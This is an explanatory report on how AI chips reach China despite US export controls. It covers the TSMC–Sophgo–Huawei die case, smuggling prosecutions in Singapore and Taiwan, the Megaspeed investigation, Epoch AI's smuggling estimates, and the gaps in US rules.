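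TSMC's liability depends partly on whether it should have recognised Huawei's involvement in the order. But US rules also barred it from making certain advanced chips for any customer in China without a licence. If this design exceeded the performance limit, TSMC may have broken that rule even if Sophgo had kept every die.

There was political pressure both for and against strict enforcement in the case. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had promised "a dramatic increase in enforcement and fines", and Jeffrey Kessler, who went on to lead BIS, told senators that the reports of TSMC chips going to Huawei were "a huge concern". But TSMC had just promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States, and Washington was negotiating with Taipei over tariffs. No official has publicly said that the investment or the tariff talks affected the investigation.

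### What TSMC could have known

In its 2024 annual report, published in April 2025, TSMC wrote that a foundry's place in the supply chain inherently limits what it can learn about the final use and users of its chips. The company said it could not guarantee that a customer would never pass the chips to a company under sanctions.

This is a fair description of the general problem, and BIS acknowledged much of it in the foundry rule, but it is less convincing as a defence in this case. TSMC knew the size of the dies and which process it was using, and it had made the similar Ascend 910 for Huawei until 2020. It could have asked why a young company with ties to bitcoin mining needed so many AI processors of that size. Sophgo might have had a good answer, but TSMC could have asked without tracking the dies after they left its factory.

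In June 2025, Taiwan's government added Huawei and SMIC to its list of organisations that Taiwanese companies need official permission to supply with strategic high-tech goods. US rules already required TSMC to refuse Huawei's orders, but the listing let Taiwan punish violations under its own law and also covered Taiwanese suppliers whose goods fell outside US controls. Like the US Entity List, it works only if the supplier knows who the real buyer is.

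### Failure or lesson

Evertiq reported that John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the discovery of TSMC chips in Huawei's processors a "catastrophic failure of export control policy". The number of dies supports this judgment, since TSMC made at least 2 million before anyone stopped the orders, and later measures could not recover them.

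BIS described the wider problem more mildly in the foundry rule, calling its controls effective but acknowledging that they had "not entirely prevented" diversion. On this view, officials learned quickly from the case. TSMC cut Sophgo off within two days of the date on TechInsights' report, the letter took effect a month later, and BIS announced the new rule 96 days after the halt. Huawei also lost this supply as soon as TSMC discovered where the dies were going.

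But BIS had known about this kind of deception for at least a year. In its 2023 guidance, BIS told foundries not to rely on a customer's description of a chip, but it set the warning threshold so high that the 910B's die may have fallen below it. BIS could have set a lower threshold then, while TSMC was still filling Sophgo's orders.

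## How finished AI chips are diverted and where the rules leave gaps

The foundry rule of January 2025 deals with chips that a foundry makes for a concealed customer, as TSMC did when it filled Sophgo's orders. Most known smuggling to China instead involves chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC openly makes for it. A company such as Dell or Super Micro then builds the chips into data-centre servers. Everyone in the chain knows that the chips need a licence for China. Smugglers only have to hide who will use the servers and where.

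TechInsights could recognise TSMC's work in a Huawei processor under a microscope, but an Nvidia chip that reached Shanghai illegally is identical to one in Texas, so investigators have to rely on invoices, customs records and counts of the servers in a building.

### How resale works

The company ordering the servers is based in a country where US rules require no licence. The seller should check who owns the company and whether it has any use for so many machines, but a new company has little history to check. The buyer then signs a statement naming the end user. The seller cannot tell from the statement itself whether it is true, and may lose the sale by asking more questions.

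For large orders, Nvidia or the server maker may send staff to see the machines installed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, mentions a broker calling himself William whose $120 million order for 2,400 chips was big enough to trigger a mandatory Nvidia inspection. The study still counts those chips as diverted. Inspectors can confirm only where the servers are on the day they visit, and the owner can ship them elsewhere later.

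Re-export from the transit country is the last chance to stop diverted servers. Customs officers there enforce their own country's laws, and a shipment from Singapore to Malaysia is ordinary trade. Once the servers reach China, the seller has little to fear, because Chinese law does not forbid selling chips under U.S. export controls.

### Singapore's fraud case

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud: Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie of the Aperia group, and Li Ming, a Chinese national at Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors say the men lied to server suppliers about who would end up with the machines. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that Dell and Super Micro servers went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. Epoch AI values the servers at about $390 million, with $250 million relating to Aperia and $140 million to Li.

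In July 2026 prosecutors extended the case to three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life, charging them with false representation. They have also charged Aperia's former finance chief, Jenny Lim, and in November they brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that Shi is the director of a Singapore firm and that the charges concern 917 servers. Police have frozen a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts, according to Tan's *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026).

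None of the charges has led to a reported conviction, and Tan's article includes no response from the accused. The article says only that the servers "might contain" Nvidia chips. In counting 15,600 chips in this case, Epoch AI therefore assumes that the chips were in the servers and went on from Malaysia to China.

The investigation began with US suspicions that DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through third countries. Singapore drew attention because 22 percent of Nvidia's billings in one quarter went there. A Singaporean minister replied that goods delivered to the country made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Both figures can be right, because a company can pay in Singapore for servers that go straight to another country, which makes sales by billing address a poor guide to where chips are.

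### Megaspeed

Megaspeed runs data centres from Singapore. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* traces it to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company that split off its Singapore operation in 2023. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 processors by November 2025. Nvidia's inspectors had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The other 50,000 or so may be in China, in a warehouse or missing only from the inventory.

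The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and US agents visited the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then one of its executives. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments gave these dates in a November 2026 joint statement that announced no charges, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

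Nvidia's account has changed. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg its checks had found everything where it should be, and that US officials had said there was no need to cut Megaspeed off. It now says it has banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed since June 2025, apart from parts and replacements the Commerce Department allowed. But Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they held no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that.

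Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed also bought from a server maker called Aivres, so the chips may have come through another company. The imports therefore do not prove that Nvidia broke its own ban, but a manufacturer's refusal to sell achieves little when the buyer has other suppliers.

Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that the company was moving Nvidia technology to China.

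### Taiwan's server case

In May 2026 Taiwanese authorities detained suspects over AI servers said to have reached China through Japan. On 24 August prosecutors in Keelung brought charges in what is probably the same case. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports nine defendants, including one person from Nvidia and two from Super Micro. Focus Taiwan's *中国に転売禁止のサーバーを転売 エヌビディア社員ら8人を起訴＝基隆地検／台湾* (2026) reports eight defendants and illicit gains of more than NT$600 million, very roughly US$20 million.

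Prosecutors say that 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 processors reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and only eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. The gains averaged about US$250,000 per server.

An order for more than eight such servers requires company staff to inspect the customer's site, according to the prosecutors. They say that an Nvidia manager named Chang authorised the release of the processors and was the "key figure", and that other defendants set up fake websites and falsified information. If they are right, the check failed because of an insider, and a stricter form for customers would have made little difference. The prosecutors are seeking the maximum five-year sentence for four defendants, including Chang.

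Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro said its cooperation with the authorities had led to the arrests of two former employees. AP's report includes no reply from the individual defendants.

### How many chips reached China

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed recent estimate of AI chip smuggling into China. Its median estimate is that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips with the computing capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of the country's AI computing capacity.

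The group calculated the figure in two ways, starting with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Allegations in indictments and press investigations added up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases, Megaspeed and a US prosecution of Super Micro employees accused of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. Prosecutors state explicitly in that indictment that $510 million worth reached China.

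Epoch AI reduced the alleged total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived. It then raised the figure to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggling. It based that rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents, which implies that Epoch AI counted roughly 130,000 of those alleged as real deliveries and multiplied them by four. The same deliveries would imply about 160,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 1.3 million at 10 percent.

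Epoch AI based its other calculation on the black market inside China. It multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

| Estimate, to the end of 2025 | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Epoch AI, chips leaving the supply chain | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
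| Epoch AI, sales inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

The estimates overlap, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI adapted the think tank's method for its black-market calculation. The evidence makes large-scale smuggling very likely, but it does not show whether smugglers supplied a modest part of China's AI capacity or more than half.

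The dies that TSMC was deceived into making for Sophgo may have given China about as much capacity for running models as dozens of smuggling operations did. By SemiAnalysis's count, the dies could have made about 1.09 million Huawei 910Cs. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C has 60 percent of an H100's performance, so that many would match about 650,000 H100s. The comparison is rough, and smuggled Nvidia chips are much better for training.

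### The country tiers

Besides buying from smugglers, Chinese companies can get chips and tools legally through gaps in the rules. Nystedt posted about four of these gaps between April 2025 and January 2026.

In April 2025 Nystedt covered the country tiers in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued that January. The rule would have required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide, with broad exemptions for 18 close partners and limits on how many chips most other countries could buy. Companies were due to comply from 15 May, but the Trump administration was already considering changes. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026, as it confirmed in its rule on remote access.

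Malaysia and Singapore were in the tier that faced limits. Without the tiers, a data-centre company in either country could import advanced chips without a US licence unless it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country. Megaspeed's November 2025 imports took place when the tiers were not in force. A licence application would at least have required US officials to review the order first.

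The November 2026 rule brings back part of that check. Advanced AI chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers high-risk for diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. In the Taiwanese case, the rule would have applied to the 50 servers sent through Indonesia but not to the eight sent through Japan. The 16 shipped directly to China already needed a licence, which the smugglers did not get.

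### Unlisted subsidiaries

In May 2025, Nystedt posted about a gap in the Entity List. A listing covered the company it named but usually not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary that BIS had not yet named. BIS had to keep finding and adding new ones.

BIS formally closed this gap in September 2025. Its Affiliates Rule applied the same restrictions to any company owned 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed organisations, with their stakes added together. The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after a trade truce between the United States and China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room*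 (2026) linked to the same truce. As with the design-software curbs of 2025, Washington traded away a control it had justified on security grounds.

Even if the rule had been in force, it would not have stopped Sophgo's orders, because Huawei has no reported stake in the company. An ownership test covers subsidiaries but not independent companies that buy on Huawei's behalf.

### Chipmaking equipment

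In October 2025 Nystedt summarised a report on chipmaking equipment by the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee found that Chinese companies spent $38 billion in 2024 on equipment from the five leading makers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and about 39 percent of the five companies' combined sales.

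Most of this trade was legal. US rules restricted particular machines and particular Chinese factories, and Dutch and Japanese rules differed, so a foreign supplier could sometimes sell what an American one could not. The congressional committee's report recommended that the allies align their rules and restrict sales to China as a whole, but it changed no rule by itself. The changes BIS listed in its November 2026 rule concern AI chips, data centres and foundries, but not sales of chipmaking equipment.

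This gap matters more as Huawei uses up its TSMC dies, because SMIC has to make the replacements and cannot expand without machines. The suspended Affiliates Rule would have helped by also covering majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Chinese chipmakers.

### Licensed H200 sales

When Nystedt posted about the H200 in January 2026, the US government was opening a legal route for exporting the chip to China. The H200 is an Nvidia processor with more memory than the H100. BIS's default had been to refuse licences for chips of this class. Under a rule published that month, it reviews applications case by case if the chip falls below set limits on performance and memory bandwidth.

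The written conditions are strict: shipments to China may not exceed half the volume sold to US customers, a US laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen its own users. But the exporter still has to trust a customer in China about what happens to the chips after delivery, and smugglers exploit the same weakness elsewhere. The November 2026 rule keeps the licence requirement for China, and its summary lists no change to the January policy.

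Licensed sales could take business from smugglers. Epoch AI notes that black-market demand seemed to fall when Washington allowed sales of the weaker H20 again in July 2025. Licensed H200 sales are unlikely to end smuggling, though, because the smuggled chips most in demand are newer models such as the B200, which exceed the limits.

### Using chips without moving them

A Chinese company can also use chips abroad without bringing them into China. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models back to China. Malaysia said it was checking the report. US rules generally allowed such arrangements, so Epoch AI left them out of its smuggling estimate.

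Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

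BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. An agency does not normally say that others wrote its regulations, and the wording fits Bessent's complaint that the Commerce Department had been too slow. It also raises doubts about how eagerly BIS will enforce the rule.

### Would tighter controls work?

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, argued in 2025 that America's lead in AI depends on having more computing power than China. It supported the Diffusion Rule and called for rigorous enforcement against smuggling networks, according to Fortune. Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". Both companies had money at stake because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia sells the chips. The prosecutions in three countries have since made Nvidia's dismissal hard to defend,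 although the total amount of smuggling is uncertain.

Enforcement takes time and effort, however. US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and had announced no charges by mid-November 2026. The new licences will also burden honest buyers in five countries, and BIS must process the applications even though it has already had to postpone its vetting of chip designers. If BIS cannot check compliance, the controls will mostly delay companies that obey them.

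Critics also say that every chip the United States withholds creates a customer for Huawei. This is plausible over several years, but the evidence for a quick effect is weak. Chinese buyers have paid up to twice the normal price for smuggled Nvidia chips, which means many still prefer them to Huawei's. Beijing restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed them again, which suggests it would promote domestic chips even if US rules were looser. Huawei's output also depends on how many good dies and memory stacks it can get, so it cannot quickly make more processors when orders rise.

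Unlike limits on finished chips, limits on chipmaking equipment directly restrict the supply of substitutes. A broad ban would give China's own toolmakers a protected market, but they would need years to match ASML or Applied Materials. If the worry is that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, closing the gap in equipment controls would be better than adding another limit on finished processors.
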